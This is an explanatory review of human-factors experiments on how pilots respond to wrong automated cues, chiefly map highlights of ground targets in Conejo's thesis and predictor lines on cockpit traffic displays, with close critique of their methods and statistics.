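# How pilots respond when automated cues direct their attention to the wrong location

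## What is target cueing, and in what ways can a cue be wrong?

Target cueing uses an automatic mark to show a person where to look. The mark may be a highlight on an electronic map, an arrow in a head-mounted display or a predicted path on a screen of nearby air traffic. Cues save time, sometimes a lot of it, but they sometimes point to the wrong place because the intelligence behind them is out of date, a sensor has failed or an image-recognition program has mistaken one object for another. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have run experiments on wrong cues in simulated cockpits since the late 1990s.

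One task in this research is finding a target on the ground from a low-flying aircraft, which Conejo (1998) describes in *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*. The pilot has studied a map beforehand and knows the target by description, such as a particular hangar. On a combat approach, the hangar may be in view for only eight to ten seconds before weapons release, and the pilot, who is also flying the aircraft, can spend only about 1.5 to 2 seconds of that looking down at a map (Conejo takes both estimates from a 1993 paper by Stiff). In that time the pilot has to match a map drawn from one angle with a view from another, and pick out one building among several that look much like it.

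Conejo uses a model by Hickox and Wickens to explain how pilots match the map to the view outside. The pilot collects evidence that the two show the same place or different places, and decides once the evidence favours one answer strongly enough. Pilots expect to be on course, so they start out leaning towards "same". Landmarks on the way to the target (lead-in features) add evidence as they come into view. A highlight makes one item on the map easy to find and raises the pilot's expectation that this item is the target. If the highlight is wrong, both effects push the pilot towards the wrong building.

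### Why search takes time, and what a cue removes

People can examine only a little of what is in front of them at a time, even though they feel that they see it all at once. *Visual attention* (Woodman, 2026) reviews the standard demonstration, in which people look for a red vertical bar among other bars that share its colour or its orientation. Each extra bar adds 10 to 50 milliseconds to the search. If the target is the only red thing on the screen, extra objects add almost no time, because the target "pops out". A highlight makes a slow search fast by giving one object a feature that its neighbours lack.

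Finding a target takes much longer in a real scene than among bars on a screen. Conejo cites a 1977 experiment by Scanlan in which finding a vehicle took 11 times as long against a simple realistic background as against a uniform one, and 24 times as long against a complex background.

Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, give a simple formula for the average time of an unaided search:

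$$ST = a + \frac{nT}{2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of non-target objects, $T$ is the time to inspect and reject one of them, and $a$ is the time to confirm the target and respond. The 2 is there because a searcher inspects, on average, half of the non-target objects before finding the target. A perfect cue cuts the total to $a + T$, because the searcher has only one object to inspect before confirming the target. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which people searched for objects around a room, a perfect cue cut the average time from 10 seconds to 5. Warden and colleagues calculate that $T$ was about 0.33 seconds and $a$ about 4.6.

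Searchers therefore spend nearly all of the remaining 5 seconds on confirmation and response. A searcher with a good cue who wants to go even faster can cut little except the confirmation, which is the only protection against a wrong cue.

The same formula suggests that a wrong cue should add little time if the searcher notices it. The searcher inspects the marked object, rejects it and starts an ordinary search, for a total of about $a + T + nT/2$, a third of a second more than with no cue. This estimate is optimistic, because an object that closely resembles the target takes longer to reject than a random one, perhaps nearly as long as confirming the real target. The large loss comes when the searcher accepts the marked object. Conejo makes the same distinction, noting that a wrong highlight may merely slow the pilot down or may lead the pilot to attack the wrong place.

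### Four kinds of wrong cue

The cue may mark a foil, an object that resembles the target, while the real target is also in view. A pilot who compares the two objects, such as two nearby hangars, against the target's description can catch the error.

A foil is harder to handle when the target is absent from the scene. To conclude that the target isn't there, the pilot has to inspect all $n$ objects, whereas a successful search needs only half of them on average. With the figures from the room search, the inspection time would double from about 5.4 seconds to about 10.8, which is more than the total time a combat pilot may have, though the two tasks differ too much to rely on the exact numbers. Conejo also describes a 1989 study in which Fisher and colleagues had people look for a word among other words, with a highlight that was right 75% of the time in one condition and 25% in the other.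 They proposed that people check the highlighted item first, then search everything else, and, if they find nothing, check the highlighted item again before they answer "absent". If so, a pilot would have two chances to mistake the foil for the target. Conejo's own ground-target experiment included both kinds of foil error, and she predicted that pilots would follow the highlight more often when the target was missing.

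An imprecise cue lands near the target but not on it. It still helps by narrowing the search, for example from thirty candidates to five. Whether it does harm depends on what lies under the mark. If a highlight falls in an empty field 200 metres short of a lone farmhouse, it will not mislead the pilot. In a row of identical barracks, the same error puts the mark on the wrong building, and the pilot cannot tell whether the cue is slightly off or correctly marks that building.

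Finally, the cue may be missing even though a target is present. This differs from having no aid, because a pilot without one knows they must search the scene themselves, while a pilot whose display normally marks targets may assume that an unmarked scene is empty. The danger is greater if the display marks one target and omits another, since someone who attends to the marked target for too long can miss the rest of the scene (attentional tunnelling).

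Warden and colleagues divide automated cueing errors into false alarms, where the system mistakes a non-target for a target, and misses, where it fails to find a true target. Marking a non-target when no target is present is only a false alarm, and giving no cue when a target is present is only a miss. Marking a non-target instead of a target that is in view is both. An imprecise cue fits neither category, because the system may have recognised the right object but marked the wrong place.

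Cue validity and reliability measure an aid's accuracy differently. Cue validity is the share of cued trials on which the cue points to the true target. Reliability is the share of all cases in which the aid is right, including those where it gives no cue, so failing to cue a target lowers reliability but doesn't affect validity.

Many studies of imperfect automation concern alarms, which signal that something is wrong without indicating where to look outside the aircraft. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, for example, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues gave pilots of simulated drones a monitor of the aircraft's system health. Two versions were 60% reliable, one prone to false alerts and the other to misses. After a false alert from such a monitor, the pilot checks the system and finds it healthy, whereas a wrong location cue leads the pilot to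 an actual building, often one that fits much of the description. Findings about alarms are therefore weak evidence about location cues, even when the alarms and cues are equally reliable.

### Right cue, wrong cue, no cue

The usual way to measure a cue's effect comes from the psychologist Michael Posner's laboratory work on attention. In *Orienting of attention*, Posner (2014) traces the idea to a 1953 experiment by J. A. Leonard in Cambridge. Leonard's participants watched six lights and responded as fast as they could when one went out. On some trials he turned off three of the lights beforehand, which left only three possible answers. He measured how far in advance he had to do this for people to respond as fast as they did with three lights from the start.

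In Posner's cueing task, the participant looks at the centre of a screen with a box on either side. One box brightens, and the participant presses a key when a target appears shortly afterwards. Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980) reported in *Attention and the Detection of Signals* that people detect a target sooner when a cue has indicated where it will appear, even when they don't move their eyes.

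Posner also varied how often the cue was right. When the target appeared at the brightened box 80% of the time, people were faster there within the first 200 milliseconds and stayed faster. When it appeared there only 20% of the time, people were still faster at the brightened box for the first 200 milliseconds, and then the advantage moved to the likelier place. So a sudden cue briefly draws attention even when it is usually wrong. This may explain why a pilot first glances at the wrong building, but it can't by itself explain why the pilot chooses it, because the pull lasts a fraction of a second and the pilot has several seconds to reconsider.

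Early cueing experiments compared only right cues with wrong ones. Woodman explains why that isn't enough: people respond faster after a right cue than after a wrong one, but the difference could come from the help of the right cue, the harm of the wrong one, or any mixture. Posner's group added neutral trials, which carried no information about the place, and these allow two subtractions:

- benefit = time with no cue − time with a right cue
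- cost = time with a wrong cue − time with no cue

*The Joint Effects of Spatial Cueing and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation* reports average response times in its first experiment of 536 milliseconds after a correct cue, 563 after a neutral one and 572 after a wrong one. Compared with neutral cues, responses were 27 milliseconds faster after correct cues and 9 milliseconds slower after wrong ones, though the 9-millisecond difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the neutral trials, the whole 36-millisecond gap between correct and wrong cues might be blamed on misdirection.

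The same logic applies to errors, which are usually the important measure for pilots. Suppose, using invented figures, that pilots choose a wrong building on 40% of trials with a wrong highlight. If they also choose a wrong building on 35% of trials with no highlight, the task is very hard and the highlight added few errors. If they do so on only 5% of trials with no highlight, the highlight caused most of the errors. Trials with no highlight are also the only direct measure of how hard the task is without help, so any claim that people follow wrong cues *because* the task is hard needs them as evidence.

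Baseline trials can also reveal that an aid isn't worth having. Conejo reports that when Fisher and Tan tested highlights that were right half the time, people were never faster with highlighting than without it, and were sometimes slower. Some studies still leave out the baseline. *Influence of Driving Experience on Visual Search, Attentional Cue Utilization*, a recent study of drivers, used Posner's task with about 75% right cues, 25% wrong ones and no neutral trials, so we can't tell from its response times how much the right cues helped and how much the wrong ones hurt.

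A poor baseline can also mislead. *Statistical learning in visual search reflects distractor rarity, not only attentional suppression* notes that people may be less alert on trials without a cue because nothing has warned them that a target is coming. In *I See What You Mean*, where the cue was the direction of another person's gaze, responses were slower on neutral trials than on trials with either a right or a wrong cue, which would make even a wrong cue look helpful. These effects probably matter less in a search that lasts several seconds. A bigger worry in the flight experiments is whether the unaided trials match the cued ones. For example, Conejo's unhighlighted scenes always contained the target, so they offer no direct comparison for scenes where the target was absent and the highlight was wrong.

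Laboratory measurements of how much cues help or hurt also can't be applied directly to the cockpit. Posner's screens were nearly empty, and a target that appears on an empty screen attracts attention by itself. He concluded that a correct cue helps only a little there, while a wrong cue slows people more because they have to pull their attention away from the wrong place. He notes that knowing where to look saves a lot of time in a cluttered scene.

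### Looking, choosing and trusting

Experiments on cues record where people look, what they choose and how much they say they trust the aid. Studies often use one of these measures as a proxy for another, but the measures can give conflicting results.

A pilot may look at the highlighted hangar, reject it and choose the one beside it. Eye-tracking would show that the highlight drew the pilot's gaze, even though the pilot chose a different hangar. Gaze also doesn't always show where a person is attending. Woodman recounts that in the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz stared at a fixed point inside a dark box, directed his attention elsewhere in it and lit the box with a spark. Without moving his eyes, he could make out the objects where he had been attending but not the others.

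Conejo, following work by Lee and Moray, points out that pilots may follow an aid they distrust if they have even less faith in their own skill, so their choices don't necessarily show how much they trust the aid. She asked her pilots how confident they were in each choice, which also differs from trust in the highlight. A pilot can be sure of a building because the river beside it matches the map, without trusting the aid.

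The terms that researchers use for people's dealings with automation depend on these differences. Reliance is acting on the automation's output, and behaviour is the measure of it. A pilot who lines up on the highlighted hangar and designates it as the target is relying on the highlight, whatever they later write in a questionnaire. (Research on alarms often uses the word more narrowly, for assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent.)

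Complacency is failing to check the automation enough to notice when it is wrong. For example, after twenty flights with correct highlights, a pilot might stop comparing the road and river near the target with the map, and so miss the mismatch on the twenty-first. Some researchers use the word for an overconfident attitude, but Conejo notes that this attitude doesn't always lead pilots to check too little.

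Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own effort to find and weigh evidence. For example, a pilot might see that the unmarked hangar fits the briefing better but still pick the marked one, assuming the system has information the pilot lacks. Automation bias overlaps with complacency, since a pilot who never looks at the unmarked hangar shows both. But the pilot in this example did look, so a display that only prompts pilots to look again might not have helped.

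Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how reliable the system is. A pilot who believes the highlight is right nine times in ten, when it is right only six times in ten, trusts it too much. Calibration describes trust in the system's average reliability, so even a pilot who knows the correct figure still has to judge, with a few seconds left, whether a particular highlight is right.

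## What did pilots do when the map highlighted the wrong ground target?

Pilots often chose the wrong target when the map highlighted it, even though they knew highlights could be wrong. Conejo found this in an experiment for her master's thesis at the University of Illinois under Christopher Wickens. With no highlight, her pilots chose correctly on about 80% of approaches. Correct highlights may have improved this slightly, and wrong ones cut it to roughly half.

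The thesis appears to be the full account of the first of two experiments that Wickens, Conejo and Gempler presented in a 1999 conference paper. The second experiment used a display of air traffic. The thesis includes the design and statistical tables in enough detail to check its conclusions, some of which are much better supported than others.

### The approaches

Conejo recruited 18 student pilots from two instrument-flying classes. They held private licences and had at least 60 hours of flying experience. She paid them $5 an hour, with a $10 bonus for the three best performers.

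Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches at a fixed 150 knots and tried to stay 400 feet above the ground. Before each approach, the pilot saw a flat map with the starting point and a description of the target, and had ten seconds to work out where the target was. During the flight, a projector showed the view ahead on a large screen, and a monitor showed a three-dimensional map that moved with the aircraft.

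The moving map came in three versions: one with no highlight, one with a single object in bright red, and one with both the red object and a blinking landmark, the last lead-in feature before the target. The blinking landmark was always the right one, but the red object was sometimes a foil, such as a hill next to the target hill. On some of these approaches, the true target was visible outside, and on others it was missing. The map still showed the missing target, so a pilot who compared the map closely with the outside view could have noticed that the map had two hills where the view had one.

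Pilots said "target" when they first thought they had found the target or that it wasn't there. Once they were sure, they said "fire" if it was there and "abort" if it wasn't. They then steered the chosen object into a square at the centre of the screen and rated their confidence as high or low. A correct choice earned 3 points with high confidence and 2 with low. An incorrect choice earned no points with high confidence and 1 with low.

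The pilots knew from the instructions that both kinds of wrong highlight might occur, but not how often. Conejo never told them whether their choices were right.

In her abstract, she puts the validity of the highlights at 60%, but this counts approaches with no highlight as valid. Twelve of each pilot's 20 approaches had either a correct highlight or none. Among the approaches that had a highlight, only 40% had a correct one, as she acknowledges in her discussion. The share also differed between the three groups of six pilots, who flew the same 20 routes with different highlights:

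| Pilots | No highlight | Correct highlight | Wrong highlight, target in view | Wrong highlight, target missing | Share of highlights that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 7–12 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 38% |
| 13–18 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 47% |

A pilot who always chose the red object would therefore have been wrong on most of the approaches that had one. The pilots got no feedback, so they couldn't learn this, and the fact that they followed the highlight isn't evidence that they would knowingly rely on an aid this bad. It is also unclear how the results apply to a better aid, because pilots who had seen a highlight be right many times might follow a wrong one more often than these pilots did.

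### Correct highlights helped little, if at all

Conejo expected correct highlights to make pilots faster and more accurate. Her averages show a small gain in accuracy and slightly slower responses:

| | No highlight | Correct highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | about 80% | about 88% |
| Average score (0 to 3) | 2.32 | 2.63 |
| Time to first response | 49.4 seconds | 51.2 seconds |
| Time from first response to final decision | 1.46 seconds | 1.59 seconds |

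(The 88% assumes that the "8% increase" in the thesis means eight percentage points.)

None of these differences was statistically significant. For the score, she reports p = 0.136, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time if highlights made no difference. For accuracy alone, p was 0.177.

The figures for the score don't quite fit together, though. Going by the totals in the thesis, the averages come from about 111 approaches with no highlight and 92 with a correct one. With groups of that size and the scatter in her table, a gap of 0.31 points should give a p of about 0.03, lower than the one she reports. The gap between man-made and natural targets (2.57 against 2.35) is too small for its reported p of 0.032. Each pair of averages would fit the other's test, which suggests that two numbers or two rows were swapped. A simpler analysis of the highlight's effect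 on score gave p = 0.095, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even if her test is right, the experiment doesn't show that correct highlights are useless. If each approach is treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about minus 2 to plus 18 percentage points. The largest possible gain was 20 points, because pilots were already right 80% of the time. So the data are compatible both with no effect and with highlights removing nearly all the errors.

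The experiment was even less able to detect a gain in speed. Conejo notes that there were usually no more than three similar objects near the target. Warden and colleagues' search formula, with their figure of 0.33 seconds to reject each object, implies that an unaided pilot would spend only about half a second on average inspecting three objects (3 × 0.33 / 2), so even a perfect cue could save no more than that. First response times in Conejo's experiment had a standard deviation of about 18 seconds, so a difference of less than about 5 seconds would have been indistinguishable from random variation. A highlight can't shorten the time it takes to fly close enough to recognise the target, which probably made up most of the 50 seconds.

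Conejo suggests several reasons for the weak benefit. The highlights were wrong more often than right, and earlier studies had found little gain from highlights that were right only half the time. The three-dimensional map, with its blue lakes and green fields, may also have made the target easy enough to find without a highlight.

Drawing on research on radiologists, she suggests that a pilot might accept a highlighted hill on weaker evidence than an unmarked one. Radiologists whose attention was directed to a likely place for a tumour detected more tumours, but mainly because they became readier to call something there a tumour. They didn't get better at telling tumours from healthy tissue, and they made more false alarms. In pilots, the same change would produce a few more correct choices when the highlight was right and a lot more errors when it was wrong.

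The confidence ratings fit this account, since Conejo attributes most of the weak gain in score to pilots being surer of their correct answers. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, by See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), reports a similar pattern, in which cue boxes on radar images raised people's confidence but not their accuracy or speed.

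### Wrong highlights caused many more errors

Pilots scored much lower when the map highlighted the wrong target. Conejo reports F = 22.32 for the effect of the highlight's validity on score; chance alone would usually give a value near 1. Scores fell by about the same amount whether the true target was in view or missing. They were slightly higher when it was missing, although Conejo had expected more errors in that case.

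She shows accuracy under wrong highlights only on a graph, but her statistical table allows a rough estimate. The effect in the table corresponds to a loss of about one point out of three compared with correct highlights. Confidence hardly changed, so nearly all of that loss must come from wrong choices, which puts accuracy somewhere around 50%. This roughly agrees with her statement that pilots facing a missing target were more likely to pick a wrong object than to call "abort".

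On these figures, a wrong highlight lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points compared with no highlight, and a correct one raised it by about 8. The highlight would have to be right nearly 80% of the time for pilots to do as well with it as without it. That threshold could be higher, since pilots might follow a more reliable highlight more readily, even when it was wrong.

This estimate compares different routes, however, because each of the 20 routes had only one kind of highlight. On a given route, the red object was always the true target, always a foil with the target in view, or always a foil with the target missing. If the routes with wrong highlights happened to have more confusing hills and buildings, pilots would have done worse on them anyway. Conejo concedes that some of her more complicated results may come from features of particular routes.

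Conejo could have made a better comparison. On each route, one group of six pilots flew with no highlight, so their errors could be compared with those of pilots who saw a wrong highlight on the same route. Instead, Conejo analysed the highlighted approaches on their own. The thesis doesn't report results for each route, so readers can't calculate the difference themselves.

The evidence is most limited for wrong highlights with the true target in view. Only four routes had this condition, one for each combination of natural or man-made target and natural or man-made landmark. Conejo discarded one of the 20 routes for every pilot because of a computer fault. It appears to have been one of these four, because her tables are missing a combination of target and landmark, and every other condition had a second route to fill the gap. That leaves three scenes and at most 36 approaches, so a single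 scene with a nearly identical foil could change the average a lot.

There were more data for missing targets, with eight routes and up to 96 approaches, but no unhighlighted trials to compare them with. A pilot who has just read a description of a hill and then sees one similar hill in roughly the right place might well say "fire" even without a red mark. That expectation probably caused some of the errors on these approaches, but there is no way to tell how many.

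The scores also record only whether a choice was right, so they don't show how many of the wrong choices were the highlighted object. Conejo writes that most pilots relied on the highlight when the target was missing, but she doesn't report how many chose each object. With two or three similar objects nearby, a few of the errors may have been ordinary mistakes.

Her statistics also overstate the amount of evidence. The test of wrong highlights has 193 error degrees of freedom, roughly the number of highlighted approaches, so she treated each approach as an independent observation. But every pilot contributed about a dozen approaches, and some pilots were presumably better than others. A standard repeated-measures analysis with 18 pilots would have had 34 error degrees of freedom. An F of 22 would probably still be significant after this correction. The small differences between scenes are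 a bigger problem, because testing more pilots on the same routes wouldn't remove them.

The wrong highlights probably caused a substantial share of the errors. The drop from 80% to around half is large, and it occurred across routes with different kinds of targets. The F value makes the size of the effect look much more certain than it is.

### How sure were the pilots?

Pilots reported high confidence in most of their wrong choices, which Conejo finds especially disturbing. She had planned to use confidence to tell whether pilots trusted the highlight too much or fell back on it because they doubted their own skills. High confidence in wrong answers would suggest too much trust, while low confidence would suggest self-doubt.

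The ratings can't bear this much weight, because the scoring rewarded pilots for claiming high confidence. Suppose a pilot thinks that the chosen object has a probability $p$ of being the target. The expected scores are:

- high confidence: $3p$
- low confidence: $2p + (1 - p) = 1 + p$

A "high" confidence rating paid more on average whenever a pilot was more than 50% sure. A pilot who knew this rule and wanted the bonus should therefore have said "high" when 60% sure as well as when 99% sure, so a wrong highlight could have made the pilot much less sure without changing the rating.

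The same scoring gave pilots little reason to be cautious, because it penalized choosing the wrong building exactly as much as calling "abort" when the target was there. In a real attack, bombing the wrong building is usually far worse than flying home. The experiment can't show whether pilots who faced those consequences would demand more evidence before saying "fire". They might, but they might not if time pressure made it harder to look for that evidence.

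Slow responses are another possible sign of doubt. Neither the time to the first response (p = 0.153) nor the time from then to the final decision (p = 0.526) differed reliably between correct and wrong highlights. Conejo takes this to mean that pilots often responded just as quickly when the highlight was wrong. She also sees signs of hesitation on some approaches with missing targets, but these depend on complicated combinations of target and landmark types that she can't explain.

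Conejo's timing data may also miss some of the pilots' hesitation. An experimenter recorded the times by pressing a key when the pilot spoke, which adds noise to the measurement of a final decision that took only about 1.5 seconds. Conejo then removed 16 approaches with extreme times, and the totals in her tables suggest that about 9 of them had wrong highlights. If a pilot stopped to question the red mark on any of these, those approaches were the most useful ones to keep.

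### Did pilots fail to look, or look and choose wrongly?

Conejo calls the pilots' behaviour complacency, meaning that they failed to confirm that the highlighted object was correct. But she didn't track their eyes, so there is no record of what they checked. A pilot who looked outside only for the hill shown in red on the map would get the same score as one who compared both hills and still chose the marked one.

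Later work gives some reason to prefer the second description. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate incorrect advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency. By that distinction, Conejo's pilots showed automation bias, because the map highlighted the wrong target and they accepted it.

This distinction is mostly about terminology, though, and complacency remains a plausible explanation. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to having several tasks compete for a person's attention. Conejo's pilots had to hold their altitude, avoid terrain, read a map and search the scene at once. According to the review, complacency also affects both experts and beginners, and simple practice doesn't cure it. So experienced military pilots might have made the same errors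 as these students.

The lack of eye tracking also limits what the experiment can show about attention. The red highlight was on the map, so the pilot still had to find the matching object outside. A wrong choice could come from looking in the wrong place, matching the map to the scene incorrectly, or accepting the highlight despite seeing a mismatch. Conejo's results show that wrong highlights led to wrong choices, but we can only infer that they did so by misdirecting the pilots' gaze.

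### The blinking landmark was not a reliable remedy

Conejo hoped that a correct highlight on a landmark would help pilots catch a wrong highlight on the target. For example, a pilot might remember that the target hill lies just beyond a bridge. If the bridge blinks on the map and the hill shown in red isn't beyond it, the pilot has a reason to reject that hill.

The blinking landmark did not generally reduce the harm from wrong highlights (F = 0.04, p = 0.96). Scores were about as low with it as without it.

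One likely reason is that the foils were close to the true targets. A landmark that leads to one hill also leads to the hill next to it, so a pilot can confirm the general area and still choose the wrong object. A landmark can reveal the error only if it helps distinguish the two objects, for example by lying between them. The pilot also has to remember where the target is relative to the landmark after ten seconds with the map.

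Conejo suggests that pilots may have overestimated how often the red highlights were right because the blinking landmarks were always correct. Of the highlighted targets, 40% were correct, compared with 60% of all highlighted objects, including landmarks.

In one apparent exception, when the landmark was man-made and the target was missing, pilots scored higher if the landmark blinked. Conejo has no explanation for this, and there are good reasons not to base a display design on it. She tested 66 effects across her two sets of analyses, so about three would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. The comparison was also largely between different people. Pilots 7 to 12 flew three of the four relevant routes with the blinking landmark, and none of them flew any of the four with the target highlight alone. If those six pilots were better at noticing missing targets, the blinking landmark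 would look helpful even if it had no effect.

Conejo also looked at which landmarks were useful whether or not they blinked. Pilots generally did better when the target and the landmark were of different kinds, such as a hill near an antenna or a building near a lake. On approaches with a correct highlight or none, they first responded earlier with these pairs (p = 0.006). She suggests that pilots use natural features to work out roughly where they are and man-made ones to fix their exact position. This seems sensible, but the pattern in response times reversed on approaches with missing targets, and only a few routes represented each combination. Landmark choice would need proper testing before it could be considered a remedy for wrong highlights.

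Her results comparing man-made and natural targets are harder to use because she interprets them inconsistently. In the results chapter, she writes that wrong highlights turned the advantage of man-made targets into a disadvantage. In the discussion, she suggests that wrong highlights may have hurt pilots' performance less on man-made targets than on natural ones. Whichever reading is correct, one confusing building could explain the result, because only three routes with a wrong highlight and the target in view were usable.

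Given these results, Conejo recommends highlighting targets only if the intelligence is guaranteed to be accurate. That is stricter than her data require, since a highlight that was right 95% of the time might do more good than harm. But with weapons, a few confident attacks on the wrong building could outweigh many slightly easier successes.

### Most pilots still liked the highlights

After the flights, Conejo asked the pilots which highlights had helped and which had distracted them. A third said the red target highlight helped most, and another third said the combination of target and landmark highlights did. More than two-thirds found neither kind distracting.

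The pilots rated the highlights without knowing their own results, so a red mark that led them to the wrong hill would have felt as helpful as one that led them to the right hill. Their ratings show that the display was pleasant to use but give very little evidence of whether it improved their choices.

The lack of feedback also makes it hard to predict how pilots would respond over a longer period. Pilots who discovered that most highlights were wrong would probably start to ignore them. In combat, however, feedback may arrive long after the attack or not at all, so its absence from the experiment may be realistic for some missions.

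### The experiment did not vary how hard the task was

In the 1999 paper, Wickens, Conejo and Gempler attribute the pilots' behaviour to the difficulty of finding the target without a cue. In the thesis, Conejo offers the related explanation that pilots doubted their memories of the map. Neither explanation was tested directly, because Conejo didn't compare a hard unaided task with an easy one or measure pilots' confidence in their own skill separately from their choices.

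Without highlights, pilots found the correct target 80% of the time. This counts against the simplest version of the difficulty explanation, that so many pilots followed the highlights only because they had no better option. Pilots also said that the simulated area had become familiar by halfway through the session, which should have made the later approaches easier.

But 80% is an average, and pilots might have been right nearly every time on some routes and only half the time on others. The difficulty explanation would gain support if the wrong highlights mainly caused errors on the harder routes. Finding as many of these errors on routes where pilots without a highlight almost never went wrong would be strong evidence against it. Conejo's design produced the data for a preliminary check on the routes where the target stayed in view, but only three of those were left, so even a clear pattern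 would have needed a new experiment to confirm it.

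## Do pilots also follow a traffic display that is wrong about the other aircraft?

Pilots in the second experiment of Wickens, Conejo and Gempler's 1999 paper also relied on a traffic display that sometimes mispredicted where another aircraft would go. As in the ground-target experiment, the pilots knew that the cue could be wrong, and Wickens and colleagues again attribute the pilots' reliance to the difficulty of the task without the cue.

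Two differences between the experiments affect how much the pilots are to blame for following wrong cues. Wrong predictions were rare in the traffic experiment, whereas most of the targets highlighted in Conejo's experiment were wrong. Pilots also can't check a traffic prediction by looking at the predicted location, because the other aircraft hasn't reached it yet.

### How the display predicts a path

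A cockpit display of traffic information (CDTI) shows pilots nearby aircraft. Researchers developed several versions in the 1990s for "free flight", a proposed scheme in which pilots would choose their own routes and take over much of the controllers' job of keeping aircraft apart. *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display* (Wickens and Morphew, 1997) describes one with a view from above and a forward view that shows altitude.

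The predictor is a line from the nose of an aircraft symbol to where the aircraft will be in 45 seconds if it continues as it is. At 325 knots, the speed the pilots flew, the line covers about 4 nautical miles.

One version of the display added a second line, the threat vector, which starts partway along the pilot's own predictor and points towards where the other aircraft (the intruder) will pass closest. Its length is the 3-mile radius of the protected zone around the pilot's aircraft. If its tip touches the intruder's line, the intruder will enter the zone unless someone changes course. Its starting point shows the time left, so a vector that starts 20 seconds along the pilot's predictor means a conflict in 20 seconds.

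All of these marks are based on the assumption that both aircraft will continue as they are. If the intruder is about to turn or level off, its predictor and the threat vector will both be wrong but consistent with each other, so a pilot who checks one against the other will not find the error.

An invented example shows how this can make things worse. A pilot is flying level at 10,000 feet. An intruder six miles away is at 8,700 feet and climbing at 2,400 feet a minute, so the display predicts that it will be at 10,500 feet when the two aircraft are closest, 45 seconds from now. The pilot wants 1,500 feet of vertical separation and descends 1,000 feet, the smallest manoeuvre that would achieve it. But the intruder's crew has permission to climb only to 9,000 feet and levels off there. The descent puts the two aircraft at the same altitude, when they would have passed 1,000 feet apart if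 the pilot had done nothing.

The predictor in this example would correct itself after about eight seconds, when the intruder levelled off, and the pilot would have more than half a minute to stop the descent. So the harm depends on whether the pilot keeps checking the display after starting to manoeuvre and how late the intruder changes its path. Conejo's red highlight, by contrast, stayed on the wrong hill for the whole approach.

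Turns can go wrong in the same way. *Horizontal Conflict Resolution Maneuvers with a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information* reports that pilots who had only a CDTI, and no instructions on how to evade, had a strong tendency to turn towards the intruder to pass behind it. If the intruder is crossing from right to left, for example, the pilot turns right, expecting it to be well to the left by the time they reach its path. If the intruder then turns left, towards the pilot, the two aircraft converge, and the pilot may be looking for the intruder on the wrong side.

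Pilots' tendency to turn towards intruding aircraft seems to be weaker in the most dangerous encounters. Ten airline pilots monitoring simulated departures from Denver generally turned towards intruders when the risk of collision was low or moderate, but no more often than chance when it was highest.

### What a correct prediction was worth

To judge whether pilots relied too much on the predictor, we need to know how much it helped when it was right. Wickens and Morphew tested this with flight instructors who averaged 341 hours of flying experience. They report 18 pilots in the abstract but 15 in the method section. The statistics fit 15, since comparing three displays with 28 error degrees of freedom requires 15 people.

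Each pilot flew 60 short encounters with a single intruder, and nine in ten would have ended in a conflict if the pilot had done nothing. The pilots could climb, descend, turn or change speed, but had to stay as close as possible to their assigned altitude, speed and heading. They used three displays:

- The baseline display had a predictor for the pilot's own aircraft but only a symbol for the intruder.
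- The intruder-predictor display added a predictor for the intruder.
- The threat-vector display had both predictors and the threat vector.

Pilots were told that the intruder would never react to them or change what it was doing, so the predictions were always sound. To simulate looking out of the window, the pilots also had to watch a strip at the top of the screen for faint ellipses. Each ellipse stayed for 15 seconds or until the pilot pressed a key to acknowledge it.

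| Measure | Effect of adding more prediction | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted conflicts | Fewer with each addition | F = 19.28, p < 0.01 |
| Actual conflicts | Fewer with each addition | F = 3.01, p = 0.09 |
| Overall workload, as pilots rated it | Lower with each addition | F = 3.08, p = 0.08 |
| Mental demand, one part of that rating | Lower with each addition | F = 9.39, p < 0.01 |
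| Time to notice an ellipse | No difference (about 4.1 seconds) | Not significant |

A predicted conflict means that the two aircraft were on course to come too close, and an actual conflict means that they did. The large drop in predicted conflicts partly reflects how much pilots relied on the lines. Pilots who could see the intruder's line steered to keep it away from their own, as instructed. This was right in the experiment, where the lines were always accurate, but the same habit would lead pilots to steer wrongly if the lines were wrong.

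The evidence that the predictor prevented actual conflicts is much weaker. With 15 pilots, a p-value of 0.09 is consistent with either a useful improvement or no improvement. Pilots with the baseline display may have noticed many conflicts later but still resolved them in time.

Ratings of mental demand suggest that the task was harder without the intruder's line, since pilots had to work out its path in their heads, but they weren't clearly much worse at keeping the aircraft apart. This complicates the explanation that pilots rely on the predictor because they can't manage without it. However, the intruders in this experiment flew steadily, which made their paths easiest to predict mentally, so the unaided task could be a lot harder in real traffic. Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007), in *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*, studied the role of difficulty more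 directly.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a predictor helps pilots decide if they need to manoeuvre, because they needed to in nearly all of the 60 encounters. In ordinary airspace, most nearby aircraft are harmless, and a wrong prediction could also lead a pilot to ignore an aircraft that was about to turn into a conflict.

The intruder's predictor didn't noticeably change the kind of manoeuvre pilots chose, but the threat vector seems to have led them to turn more. Pilots with the threat vector flew longer paths than those with the two predictors alone (p = 0.05), though the evidence for an overall difference in sideways deviation was weaker (p = 0.10). If this effect is real, the choice of symbols influences which way a pilot goes when the prediction is wrong.

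Pilots also missed about 30% of the ellipses with every display, so better predictions didn't free them to look elsewhere. Wickens and Morphew take this as evidence that traffic displays keep pilots' heads down for a substantial part of the time. Their experiment had no condition without a traffic display, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from the traffic task and how much from flying the simulator. The ellipses were also unrelated to the intruder, so pilots couldn't learn anything about the other aircraft's location by looking up at the strip.

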